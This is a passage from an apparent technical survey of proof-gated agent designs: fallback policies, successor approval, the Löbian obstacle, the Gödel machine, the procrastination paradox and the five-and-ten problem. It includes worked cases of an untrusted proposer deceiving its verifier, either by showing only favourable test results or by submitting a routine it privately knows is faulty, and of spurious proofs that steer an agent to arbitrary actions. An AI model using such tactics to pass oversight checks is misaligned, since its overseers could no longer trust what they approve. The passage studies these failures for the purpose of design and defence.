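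Requiring a proof makes it somewhat harder to approve a maximising successor. An ideal maximiser is easily shown to do at least as well as the default, because the default is one of its options. But a real program has limited time and imperfect estimates, and someone has to prove that its actual choices meet the standard. However, a successor could collect every verified proposal it finds and take the one with the highest proven expected utility. Approving that successor requires much the same proof as approving an ordinary meliorizing one, and faces the same Löbian obstacle. This successor would still pursue high expected utility as far as its proofs allowed.

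A default sets only a lower limit, so designers might add an upper one. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong considers agents that aim to keep expected utility within a range. In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. An agent that always picks the higher number averages about 8.3, which is above the range. No consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average within the range, but choosing at random gives an average of 5. The agent therefore can't meet its aim by maximising any utility function over those actions.

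Armstrong concedes that an agent can stay within the range by mixing an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency, which is a serious flaw in the design. In the register puzzle, an agent that knew the answer but had to keep its expected earnings at $10 could write the right numbers half the time and otherwise do nothing. It could also write the right numbers about 99% of the time and deliberately incur the $1,000 penalty the rest of the time. Both policies average $10, so the upper limit doesn't distinguish between them. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes SatisfIA, a continuing project on alternative designs in which agents fulfil goals stated as constraints and have no objective function to maximise.

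### Evidence that overturns an estimate

Under the goal rule, a proposer gains nothing by hiding information, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else the verifier learns. While defending the 2013 paper against a critic, Yudkowsky said that separating the proposer from the verifier won't work for expected-utility agents, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an estimate.

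This gives an untrusted proposer a way to cheat. Suppose it suggests two numbers for the registers, and they have a 50% chance of being right before any tests. A noisy test returns "right" for 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The proposer runs the test six times, with independent errors, and gets "right" twice and "wrong" four times. It shows the verifier only the two "right" results.

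Each "right" multiplies the odds by 9, and each "wrong" divides them by 9.

| Evidence used | Odds that the numbers are right | Probability | Expected value of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two favourable results | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | about $7.56 |
| All six results | 1 to 81 | 1.2% | about −$987.56 |

The write passes against a default worth $0, given the evidence the verifier sees. The arithmetic is correct and the two results are real. The verifier could account for the proposer possibly hiding bad results, but designers would then have to understand how the untrusted proposer selects evidence.

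### Fixing the definition of EU in advance

Designs such as the suggester-verifier architecture have a partial answer, because they fix the definition of EU before the proposer starts work. Soares writes the expected utility of an action as

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)],

where U is utility, O = o says that the agent has made observation o, and do(A := a) says that something sets the agent's action to a. The proposer can't choose which evidence goes into this expression. If o contains all six test results, the target theorem is about the expected value given all six, and a proof based on the two favourable ones proves the wrong statement. The verifier rejects it.

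The probabilities are part of the definition of a fixed number. The claim that one such number is at least as large as another is an ordinary mathematical statement, and a proof of it stays valid whatever anyone learns later. A new observation does change which number matters for the next decision, and it may mean that the agent should no longer carry out a plan it approved earlier.

This answer depends on Fallenstein and Soares's definition of the proposer as a deterministic algorithm that receives only the observation o. Suppose instead that the proposer also has private information. Of a hundred routines for writing to the registers, ninety-nine write 2 and 6 and one writes the wrong numbers, and nothing in o indicates which. Given o, each routine has a 99% chance of success and an expected value of $9.80, so the proposer can give a valid proof for any of them. A hostile proposer that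 knows which routine is faulty submits that one every time, and the agent loses $1,000 every time. This happens even though all the proofs are valid and EU is correctly defined as what someone who knew only o should expect.

To close this gap, designers must either include everything the proposer can observe in o, which the verifier receives, or prevent the proposer from observing anything outside o. This is a requirement on sensors and communication channels, much like the requirement that no command reach the motors without a proof.

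Computing power sets another limit. The answer works when the proposer proves an exact inequality between two expected utilities. In a complicated environment, the proposer may only be able to estimate them, for instance with simulations. If the verifier accepts estimates, the proposer can run a thousand simulations and report the ten that favour its action, and Yudkowsky's objection applies again. The verifier could choose the simulations itself, but it would then have to do some of the work that designers hoped to leave to the proposer.

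## Passing a fallback on to a successor

A proposer may suggest building a successor. The parent applies the same target theorem to this suggestion as to any other action, so it needs a proof that building the successor has at least as much expected utility as the parent's default action. This is harder than judging a single movement or command because the successor will act on proofs the parent hasn't seen, and will take its own default action when it has no proof.

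Soares works out what the parent has to prove by representing the world as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The parent is one node in the graph, and it can affect another node that can hold an agent. The parent builds a successor by taking an action that makes this other node follow a chosen policy.

### What the parent has to prove

Suppose the parent has observed o and is considering an action a that installs a successor with policy π′. The successor has its own fallback policy π′_fb and checks proofs in its own theory T′. Let EU′(o′, a′) be the expected utility if the parent takes a and the successor then observes o′ and takes action a′.

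V_old is the expected utility of the parent's default action, EU(o, π_fb(o)). V_new is the expected utility if the parent builds the successor and the successor then takes its default action, averaged over the observations it might make.

| Condition | What T must prove |
|---|---|
| Design | For every o′, the successor either takes π′_fb(o′) or takes an action a′ for which T′ proves EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) |
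| Fallback | V_new ≥ V_old |
| Soundness | Whatever T′ proves is so |
| Construction | If the parent takes a, the successor follows π′ with probability 1 |

It isn't enough for these conditions to be true. The parent's theory T has to prove them, since the parent's verifier accepts nothing else.

The parent can usually establish the design condition by reading the successor's code. The successor may be a different program, as long as it departs from its fallback only when it has the right kind of proof. That proof must be about the parent's utility function, so a successor that proves its actions good by some other measure doesn't qualify. A successor that requires so much of a proof that it never acts on one still satisfies the design condition, but the fallback condition keeps it from doing worse than the parent's default.

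In the fallback condition, V_new is the value the parent would get if the successor always took its default action, even though the successor may do something better. V_new also reflects any value lost in building the successor. Suppose a robot's default is to stand still, which is worth 0.50, and building a copy uses battery power. Building a copy that also stands still might then be worth only 0.49, so the condition fails even though the two fallback policies are identical.

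### From the conditions to the target theorem

The parent can now derive its target theorem inside T.

1. Take any observation o′ that the successor might make. By the design condition, the successor either takes its default action or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good as the default.
2. If it takes its default action, its action is exactly as good as the default.
3. If it has a proof, the soundness condition implies that the proved inequality is true.
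4. In both cases, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).
5. This holds for every o′. Multiplying each side by the probability of o′ and adding up shows that the successor's actual policy is worth at least V_new.
6. By the construction condition, taking action a really does install that policy. So EU(o, a) ≥ V_new.
7. By the fallback condition, V_new ≥ V_old.
8. Therefore EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)), which is the target theorem.

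For example, suppose a delivery robot's default is worth 0.50. The robot considers a successor that has a 60% chance of finding its route clear and a 40% chance of finding it blocked.

| Successor's observation | Probability | Value of its default | Value of what it actually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 0.70 | 0.90 (proved action) |
| Blocked | 40% | 0.45 | 0.45 (default action) |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.72 |

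The parent can approve the successor without the last column, knowing only that the average will be at least 0.60, which is more than 0.50. This is consistent with the Vingean principle, because the parent never predicts which action the successor will find or whether it will find one. The drawback is that the parent can credit the successor only with the value of its fallback. If the new fallback were worth 0.45 on average, the argument would fail even if the successor would actually achieve 0.72.

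### When the construction can fail

A parent can rarely be certain that it will install exactly the program it intended. Soares mentions cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents competing for control of the same node as things that could interfere. Certainty is possible in some artificial worlds. His example is Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots run programs and can build other robots. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that its construction will work.

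For less tidy worlds, Soares merges the construction and fallback conditions into one. Let q be the probability that the construction fails, and U_fail the expected utility if it does. The parent must prove

q · U_fail + (1 − q) · V_new ≥ V_old.

The rest of the derivation goes through as before, with the successor's actual policy worth at least V_new whenever the construction succeeds.

Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.50, the new one 0.60 and a failed construction 0. The condition becomes

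0.60(1 − q) ≥ 0.50,

so q can be at most 1/6. The construction may fail at most one time in six. More generally, if V_new is greater than both V_old and U_fail, the highest acceptable failure probability is (V_new − V_old)/(V_new − U_fail), or certainty if that fraction exceeds 1.

| Old fallback | New fallback | Value of a failed construction | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
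| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | any |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | none |

A failed construction may leave a machine running corrupted code, and it is hard to prove much about what such a machine will do. The parent can always use 0 for U_fail, since that is the lowest utility on the scale, but it then needs either a very reliable construction process or a successor with a much better fallback. If an agent only wants to copy itself, the copy's fallback is worth the same as its own, and failure is worth less than that, then even a tiny chance of failure prevents the agent from proving that copying is at least as good as its own fallback.

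One remedy, suggested by the third row, is for the parent to keep running until it has confirmed that the successor works, so that it can resume its old fallback if the successor fails. If that fallback is still worth 0.50, the failure rate no longer matters.

### What happens along a chain

The successor may build its own successor, which must meet the same conditions relative to the first successor's fallback. If the original fallback is worth 0.50 and the next is worth 0.60, the one after that must be worth at least 0.60. The provable value of the fallback therefore can't fall at any handover.

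The fallback's value can still drop between handovers because of bad news. If the delivery robot's successor finds its route blocked, its default is worth 0.45, and it may approve a successor of its own whose fallback is also worth only 0.45. The parent's average of 0.60 already includes this possibility.

When construction is unreliable, the fallback's value must rise with each successor. If each construction fails one time in six and failure is worth 0, each new fallback must be worth at least 1.2 times the old one. Starting from 0.50, and ignoring any new information from observations, the next three fallbacks must be worth at least 0.60, 0.72 and 0.864. A fourth would have to be worth about 1.04, but the scale ends at 1, so the chain stops after three successors. A failure rate of 1% would allow 68 successors.

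The conditions keep the fallback's expected utility from falling, but they allow the fallback itself to change. Designers might start with "do nothing" because they understand it. A few generations later, the fallback could be an elaborate program that no human has read, with a proof that its expected utility is higher. The agent can't simply return to "do nothing" then, because that would have lower expected utility by its own definition. Designers who want every generation to keep the original fallback policy have to add that as a separate requirement.

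### If the first fallback was misjudged

Designers might think that "do nothing" is worth 0.50 when it is really worth 0.10. If the definition of EU gives the correct value, every proof in the chain is still right, but the inherited guarantee is only 0.10. A later successor may bring a fallback worth 0.60, which its descendants will then have to match, but no condition requires this improvement.

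The damage lasts longer if the mistake is in the definition of EU, because successors that use the same definition repeat it. Suppose "do nothing" is worth 0.80 but the definition assigns it 0.50. The parent can replace it with a fallback worth 0.60, which loses 0.20 whenever a successor has no proof. The successor won't reverse the change, since it calculates that going back would lower EU by 0.10.

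If the definition overvalues the original fallback instead, successors keep it even when a better one is available. A fallback worth 0.10 but valued at 0.50 will block a replacement worth 0.40 in every generation. An agent that misjudges its fallback makes a bad decision, and if it builds successors, it also determines which fallback they will have. There is therefore a stronger reason to check the first fallback independently when the agent can replace itself.

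### Where the soundness condition fails

Only step 3 of the derivation uses the soundness condition. The Löbian obstacle arises there because a consistent T can't prove this condition for a successor that also uses T.

A better fallback doesn't help. Even if V_new were 0.99, the parent would still have to rule out the successor abandoning its fallback because of a valid proof of a false statement. A successor that always runs its fallback avoids the problem, as do the children that never act. The parent can therefore hand over to a good enough fixed controller but not, by this argument, to another proof-gated agent that uses T.

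Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions, both of which give the successor a different theory from its parent's. The simpler one, which they don't find satisfactory, is the finite descending chain from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, with ZFC as the base theory T₀. A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, which allows seven rewrites. The last agent can still check proofs about ordinary actions, and the fallback it inherited met the standard at every handover, but it can't use the same argument to justify another rewrite.

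### An endless chain for a restricted class of statements

The more promising solution comes from Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a technical note on work with Paul Christiano. Each theory Tₙ in this sequence consists of Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

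For any particular n, Tₙ can check by calculation whether n encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, the check never finds one, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The indices increase rather than decrease, and the sequence never ends.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for statements of the form "for every number k, ψ(k)", where a computer can decide ψ(k) for each k. A parent that uses Tₙ can reason as follows.

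1. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves a statement of this form that is false.
2. Then some particular k is a counterexample, and a finite calculation shows it.
3. Tₙ₊₁ can carry out that calculation, so it also proves that the statement is false.
4. Tₙ₊₁ is then inconsistent, which contradicts what Tₙ has proved.

The parent can therefore trust any statement of this form that its successor proves. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", read as "for every time t, the world is not destroyed before t". This statement qualifies if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before t. A promise that the agent will reach a goal at some unspecified time doesn't qualify, because no finite calculation could refute it.

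These theories also get weaker along the sequence, because each proves everything the next one does and a little more. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. An agent that starts there can have arbitrarily many generations of successors with theories of similar strength.

The ordinary target theorem compares two expected utilities and may not have the required form. Fallenstein and Soares therefore replace each expected utility with a discounted sum, in which the agent receives some utility at every time step and later steps count for less. The claim that an action is at least as good as the default then becomes the claim that, for every finite period, the utility the agent has received from the action, plus the most it could still receive, is at least the utility it would have received from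 the default.

Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding up to 1. A proposer claims that an action yielding 0.4 at each step is as good as a default yielding 0.5. After four steps, the action has earned 0.375 and could earn at most 0.0625 more, for a total of 0.4375. The default has already earned about 0.469. This finite calculation refutes the claim, as step 2 of the argument requires. The method requires the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights to be computable rational numbers. Fallenstein and Soares say it gives a result like their original one, but omit the details.

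*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) clarifies how far this approach can go. It credits the logicians Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with showing that a computer can generate an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Such sequences also exist when each theory must trust the next one's statements of the form "for every x there is a y", such as "the agent eventually answers every request".

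No program can list an endless sequence of theories in which each correctly proves that the next is trustworthy about all statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, ...". An example of such a statement is "for every tolerance, there is a time after which the error always stays within it".

Full trust between theories is possible, but Fallenstein notes that an endless sequence of such theories from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff is consistent yet unsound, so some of what the theories prove is false. An agent that used one of them could accept a valid proof that an action is at least as good as its default when the action is worse, so it would no longer be guaranteed to do at least as well as its default.

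More recent work still treats the obstacle as unsolved. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the goal of fully certifying a successor with the weaker goal of approximate trust over a limited period.

### Trust without a proof gate

Demski and colleagues instead consider an agent that maximises expected utility and doesn't need proofs to act. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They aim to show that an agent has no reason to rewrite itself, whereas Soares aims to show that it may do so.

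The result for agents that choose a whole policy at once doesn't involve one agent trusting another, because a single calculation determines every choice. The more interesting theorem concerns an agent that chooses separately at each observation and doesn't know what its later self will choose.

1. A self-modifying action has an outward effect now and forces one later choice. It is worth as much as an outwardly identical action without the rewrite, given that the later choice turns out the same way.
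2. The best combination of an ordinary action now and a choice later is worth at least as much as that.
3. The later self will choose by maximising expected utility. The agent expects this to go at least as well as if it had picked the later half of the best combination itself.
4. So the best ordinary action is worth at least as much as the self-modifying one.

The theorem needs assumptions that rule out coordination failures between the two choices. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. It would gain by pressing green and forcing its other self to do the same, so it has a good reason to modify itself.

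Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge their limitations. Each self-modification may change only one later choice. Step 3 also requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, drops this assumption and instead allows an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

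This theory has no fallback policy. An agent that maximises expected utility always has some action that looks best, so it never needs a default for when it lacks a proof. The nearest equivalent is the best ordinary action, which is the standard for judging self-modification. But designers can't examine that action in advance, as they could with "do nothing", because it depends on the agent's beliefs at the time.

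This matters most when those beliefs are poor. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited computing power may start with almost arbitrary beliefs because it hasn't had time to think. A proof-gated agent in that position would take its default action, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would act on those beliefs. Demski and colleagues hope to fix this with further conditions on how the agent forms its beliefs, and they don't add a default action for the meantime.

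## How the choice of default changes what can be proved

Under the comparison criterion, the target theorem mentions the default action, so designers who choose a default also choose what the proposer has to prove. Some defaults are easy to reason about. For example, if an agent that controls two registers does nothing, the registers stay at 0. Carrying on as before is much harder to reason about when it includes searching for proofs and acting on them.

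### The Gödel machine's target theorem

The Gödel machine has a default of this kind. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that starts with two programs running in parallel. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other, the proof searcher, generates candidate rewrites and proofs about them. A rewrite may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

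The proofs use a formal theory A, whose axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment as far as the designers know it, and a utility function u. Typically u is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. A single bit, the switchbit, determines whether the machine hands control to the candidate rewrite. The target theorem is

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0).

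In words, switching at t₁ has higher utility than continuing. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking a proof takes time. A proof doesn't have to calculate either utility. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that it is worthwhile without knowing by how much.

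The right-hand side is the value of the default, and it can be high. A machine that continues also keeps searching, so the value of continuing includes whatever better rewrites it would find later. Suppose the machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 per step. A proposed rewrite earns 2 per step but never searches again, so it is worth 200. If the machine would otherwise find a rewrite that earns 3 per step after n more steps, continuing is worth

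n + 3(100 − n) = 300 − 2n.

The proposed rewrite is better only if n is more than 50.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. If A is consistent, any rewrite that passes the target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. In the proof, the machine can either switch now or keep searching, and the second option includes every rewrite it might adopt later. If waiting for one of those were better, the machine couldn't have proved that switching now was better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum, meaning a program that beats its near neighbours but not some very different program.

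The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what the existing proof searcher would have found in the remaining time. The argument also needs the target theorem to be true, which consistency does not guarantee, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. The theorem covers only rewrites that pass, and does not guarantee that any will.

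### Why no rewrite may ever pass

The first rewrite has to beat everything the machine might find later, so it will probably look like a jump straight to the optimum. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, an online post about agents that reason about their own proofs, asked whether the machine would ever find such a rewrite or would go on searching forever.

Fallenstein and Soares's objection to strict comparisons gives a reason to expect an endless search. They treat the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to rewrite itself into the same kind of agent with the same kind of fallback. The value of continuing to search therefore depends on which proposals the machine will accept later. The machine can't rule out that A is inconsistent, so it can't rule out that a proof using the inconsistency will later lead it to accept the best possible policy. So it can't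 prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search.

Strangely, a fault in the machine's theory counts in favour of continuing, because a strict comparison has to hold even if the fault leads to the best possible result by luck. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses the same fault as a danger, since a successor with an inconsistent theory can prove that any action reaches its goal, including actions that don't.

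The argument is slightly too broad because it ignores what the machine loses by waiting. Suppose again that the machine has 100 steps left, no step can earn more than 1, and the present program earns 0.6 per step. If the machine continues, it must run the present program for at least one more step before it can adopt another. So it can prove, without assuming that A is consistent, that continuing is worth at most 0.6 + 99 = 99.6.

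| Rewrite | Value of switching now | Can the machine prove it beats 99.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 1 per step | 100 | yes |
| Earns 0.9 per step | 90 | no |

The rewrite that earns 1 per step resembles an example in the discussion of *AI reflection problem*, where the machine can press a lever that gives it the maximum reward. Such a machine can prove that always pressing the lever is optimal, and it switches. The rewrite that earns 0.9 is more typical. Continuing is worth only 60 if the proof searcher never finds anything, but the machine has to compare the rewrite with 99.6.

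The machine could lower that figure by proving that its proof searcher will find nothing for a while. If it proves that the present program will run for 26 more steps, continuing is worth at most 15.6 + 74 = 89.6, so the rewrite passes. For a deterministic searcher with known inputs, such a proof exists whenever the claim is true, because a finite calculation can verify it. But the obvious calculation is to run the search in advance, and the 26 steps will probably have passed by the time it finishes.

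### Replies and repairs

Schmidhuber, writing before Fallenstein and Soares, discusses the general problem of unprovable improvements. He accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that someone could construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. This doesn't worry him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

That comparison fails here. People who believe that A's theorems are true can work out that the machine won't adopt the 0.9 rewrite, so continuing is worth about 60 and switching would be better. The machine is stuck because it can't use the belief about A that its designers relied on when they built it.

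Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ instead of >. This change doesn't help with the 0.9 rewrite, since 90 is still less than 99.6.

Another repair would be to add the axiom "A is consistent". But the machine would then check later proofs in the enlarged theory, which it can't prove consistent. Participants in the *AI reflection problem* discussion considered letting the machine take actions that it proves are good assuming its theory is consistent. One of them objected that such a machine could copy its theorem prover but not the decision rule that allowed the copying. Proving that an action is good if the theory is consistent doesn't let the machine prove that the action is good.

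The difficulty would disappear if the machine assigned a small enough probability to A being inconsistent. If that probability were one in a million, the possibility could add at most 0.0001 to the value of continuing, since the remaining rewards total at most 100. However, a commenter in the same discussion points out that a Gödel machine averages over possible states of the environment, not over possible answers to mathematical questions. It therefore assigns no probability to the consistency of A.

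The simplest repair may be to choose a different default. A commenter suggested splitting the machine into a program O that acts on the world and a fixed program M that searches for proofs. At first O does nothing. Whenever M proves that some program O′ has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′ and continues searching. A proposal now has to beat running O from now on, without any rewrites that M might find later. In the example, O is worth 60 and the 0.9 rewrite passes.

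M can never improve itself, although it can install an O that improves itself. The commenter also acknowledged that the design treats programs as if they existed outside the world, so O might accidentally destroy the hardware that runs M. Another participant thought that any solution would require M to reason about being modified by O, bringing back the problem of self-reference.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a class of self-improving programs is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits its global optimality guarantee. But they report that practical systems have replaced proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and uses external benchmarks to judge the results. A system that compares test scores doesn't need to prove anything about what it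 would find by continuing to search, but it gives up the optimality guarantee.

### The procrastination paradox

The Gödel machine trusts its future decisions too little to compare them with a rewrite, but an agent can also trust its future decisions too much. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same situation at the next step, with the same code. Fallenstein and Soares show that such an agent may wait forever, a result known as the procrastination paradox.

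They formalise the example with a single observation ô and two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting:

EU(ô, 1) = 1

EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb)(ô))

π_fb(ô) = 1.

Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth as much as what the same agent does next. Because the default is to press, the agent may wait only after the proposer proves EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1), which means that waiting is worth at least 1.

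Suppose T contains the soundness schema for its own proofs. The proposer can then use the designers' argument by cases to prove in T that whatever the agent does next is at least as good as its default. The default, pressing, is worth 1, and waiting now is worth as much as whatever the agent does next, so waiting is worth at least 1.

The verifier accepts this proof, so the agent waits. Every later step is identical, so the agent never presses the button.

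The definition of EU contributes to the problem. If the agent always waits, the equation for waiting becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which is true for any value of EU(ô, 0). The correct value is 0, since nobody presses the button, but the equation alone doesn't imply this.

A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, but the paradox also occurs with consistent theories, so inconsistency alone does not explain it. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, meaning that their axioms can be true only of a number system that contains extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

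In the button example, the agent at step i uses the theory Tᵢ and waits exactly when Tᵢ proves that some later agent will press the button. Tᵢ proves that the next agent either presses or has a proof in Tᵢ₊₁ that someone after it will press. Since Tᵢ also proves that Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, it proves that someone will press in either case, so the agent at step i waits. The same argument applies at every step, so nobody presses. Each theory has still proved that somebody presses at some step, which can be true only if that step is a nonstandard number, later than every step the agents will ever reach.

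### The same missing proof with a different default

Now let T be ZFC. The proposer's argument fails because ZFC can't prove its own soundness schema. Assuming that the theorems of ZFC are true, no other argument will get the agent to wait. If the proposer submitted a valid proof that waiting is worth at least 1, the agent would wait at this step and every later one, which would make the theorem false. Without a proof, the agent takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

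This solution depends on a well-chosen default. Suppose the designers make waiting the default, perhaps because it looks harmless. An agent without a proof waits, and because every step presents the same situation, it never presses the button.

How likely the button is to stay unpressed depends on the acceptance rule. With ≥, the proposer has to prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting. The proof is short and easy because pressing is worth 1, the highest possible value. The button stays unpressed only if the proposer fails to submit this proof.

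With a strict >, the proposer can never submit a valid proof that pressing is better than waiting, assuming that the theorems of T are true. If it did, the agent would press. But the agent would also press at the next step if it waited now, so waiting would also be worth 1 and the theorem would be false. Because the agent never receives such a proof, it waits forever, and this makes pressing strictly better.

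| Default | Rule | What the proposer must prove | Result if T's theorems are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | ≥ | Waiting is worth at least 1 | No proof arrives, and the agent presses |
| Wait | ≥ | Waiting is worth at most 1 | The agent presses if it gets the easy proof, and otherwise waits forever |
| Wait | > | Waiting is worth less than 1 | No proof arrives, and the agent waits forever |

The Gödel machine has something close to a waiting default with a strict rule. For an agent with an urgent task, "carry on as before" can be a dangerous default even though each step is harmless.

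### Ways out of endless waiting

Discounting removes this version of the paradox. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a press by 10%, so that

EU(ô, 0) = 0.9 × EU(ô, sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb)(ô)).

Nothing is worth more than 1, so waiting is worth at most 0.9, and T can prove this without assuming its own soundness. Pressing then passes even with a strict rule and a waiting default. The definition also now gives endless waiting its correct value of 0, since 0 is the only number equal to 0.9 times itself.

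Discounting doesn't suit every goal. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a supporter of discounting was unsure whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some fixed time and then died could ever be almost as good as one that continued indefinitely. If not, very late events still matter, and an agent that discounts them has the wrong goal.

A deadline also works. If the agent knows that the tenth step is the last, the agent at that step can't leave the job to a successor, so it presses the button. With a distant deadline, though, an agent may still delay for a very long time. Several commenters doubted that the paradox matters, since real agents don't have infinitely many successors. One answer was that people see at once that the button won't get pressed unless someone presses it, and a theory of reasoning that misses this is incomplete.

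Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't help by itself. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes agents that consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that some later agent will press it. If that probability were below 1 at some step, the agent there would press the button, and earlier agents could rely on that. The only consistent answer is a probability of 1 at every step, but the oracle can give this answer even if no agent ever presses the button.

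Some proposed solutions to the Löbian obstacle bring the paradox back. *Vingean Reflection* reports that one of them, Marcello's Waterfall, fails because the agent believes its future self will reach the goal and so puts it off forever, but that Parametric Polymorphism and a modified waterfall avoid this.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the button example, a good default protects the agent whenever a proof fails to arrive, but it can't protect the agent from a valid proof of a badly chosen statement. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its default is to take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how the agent can still end up with the $5.

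Their agent knows its own source code and the code of its simple world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form:

(if I take the $5, I get x) and (if I take the $10, I get y).

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. This looks safe because the $5 is never the better choice.

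Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". Then:

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds one.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
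5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 are about two short programs, and the agent's theory can carry them out itself. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The theory can be sound and the proof is valid. P is also true, but only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and note that more thinking doesn't correct the error.

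They also admit that they "slightly cheated", because the problem depends on which action is the default. If the default were the $5 and a proof led to the $10, the same reasoning would make the agent take the $10. A spurious proof leads an agent away from its default, so it does harm when the default is the better action. This is a problem because designers try to choose good defaults.

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, explains which proof-gated agents are vulnerable to this problem. Under the goal rule, an agent proves "if I take action a, I reach the goal" and then takes a, so if the proof is valid, it reaches the goal. Likewise, under a threshold criterion of at least $7, an agent can't take the $5 on a valid proof, because the proof's conclusion would be false. But an agent that compares proposals with a default also has to prove an "if" statement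 about an action it doesn't take, and that statement can be true simply because the agent doesn't take the action.

Suppose an agent in the register puzzle compares payouts in this way and leaves the registers at 0 by default. The proposer suggests writing 3 and 5 and submits a proof of "if the agent writes 3 and 5, it gets −$1,000, and if it leaves the registers alone, it gets −$1,001". If the proposer searches for exactly this proof, the same eight steps show that the sentence is provable. The agent then writes the numbers and loses $1,000, even though its default would have paid $0.

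Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory) describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by someone else and acts on it if the proof is valid and shows an action to be best. The supplier searches all possible proofs for a spurious one that favours the worse action, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it finds one. Slepnev concludes that a supplier of valid proofs can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions, which undermines the basic idea of an agent that acts only on verified proofs.

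### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to treat both notes alike. The agent looks for any proof about what each action pays, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. In the simple world, the honest proof is very short, so the agent takes the $10. But Slepnev points out that a long calculation in the part of the world that pays the $10 makes the honest proof longer. The spurious proof doesn't need that calculation, so it stays about the same length, and the agent may find it first. In a proof-gated design, the proposer decides which proofs to submit, so designers can't rely on search order.

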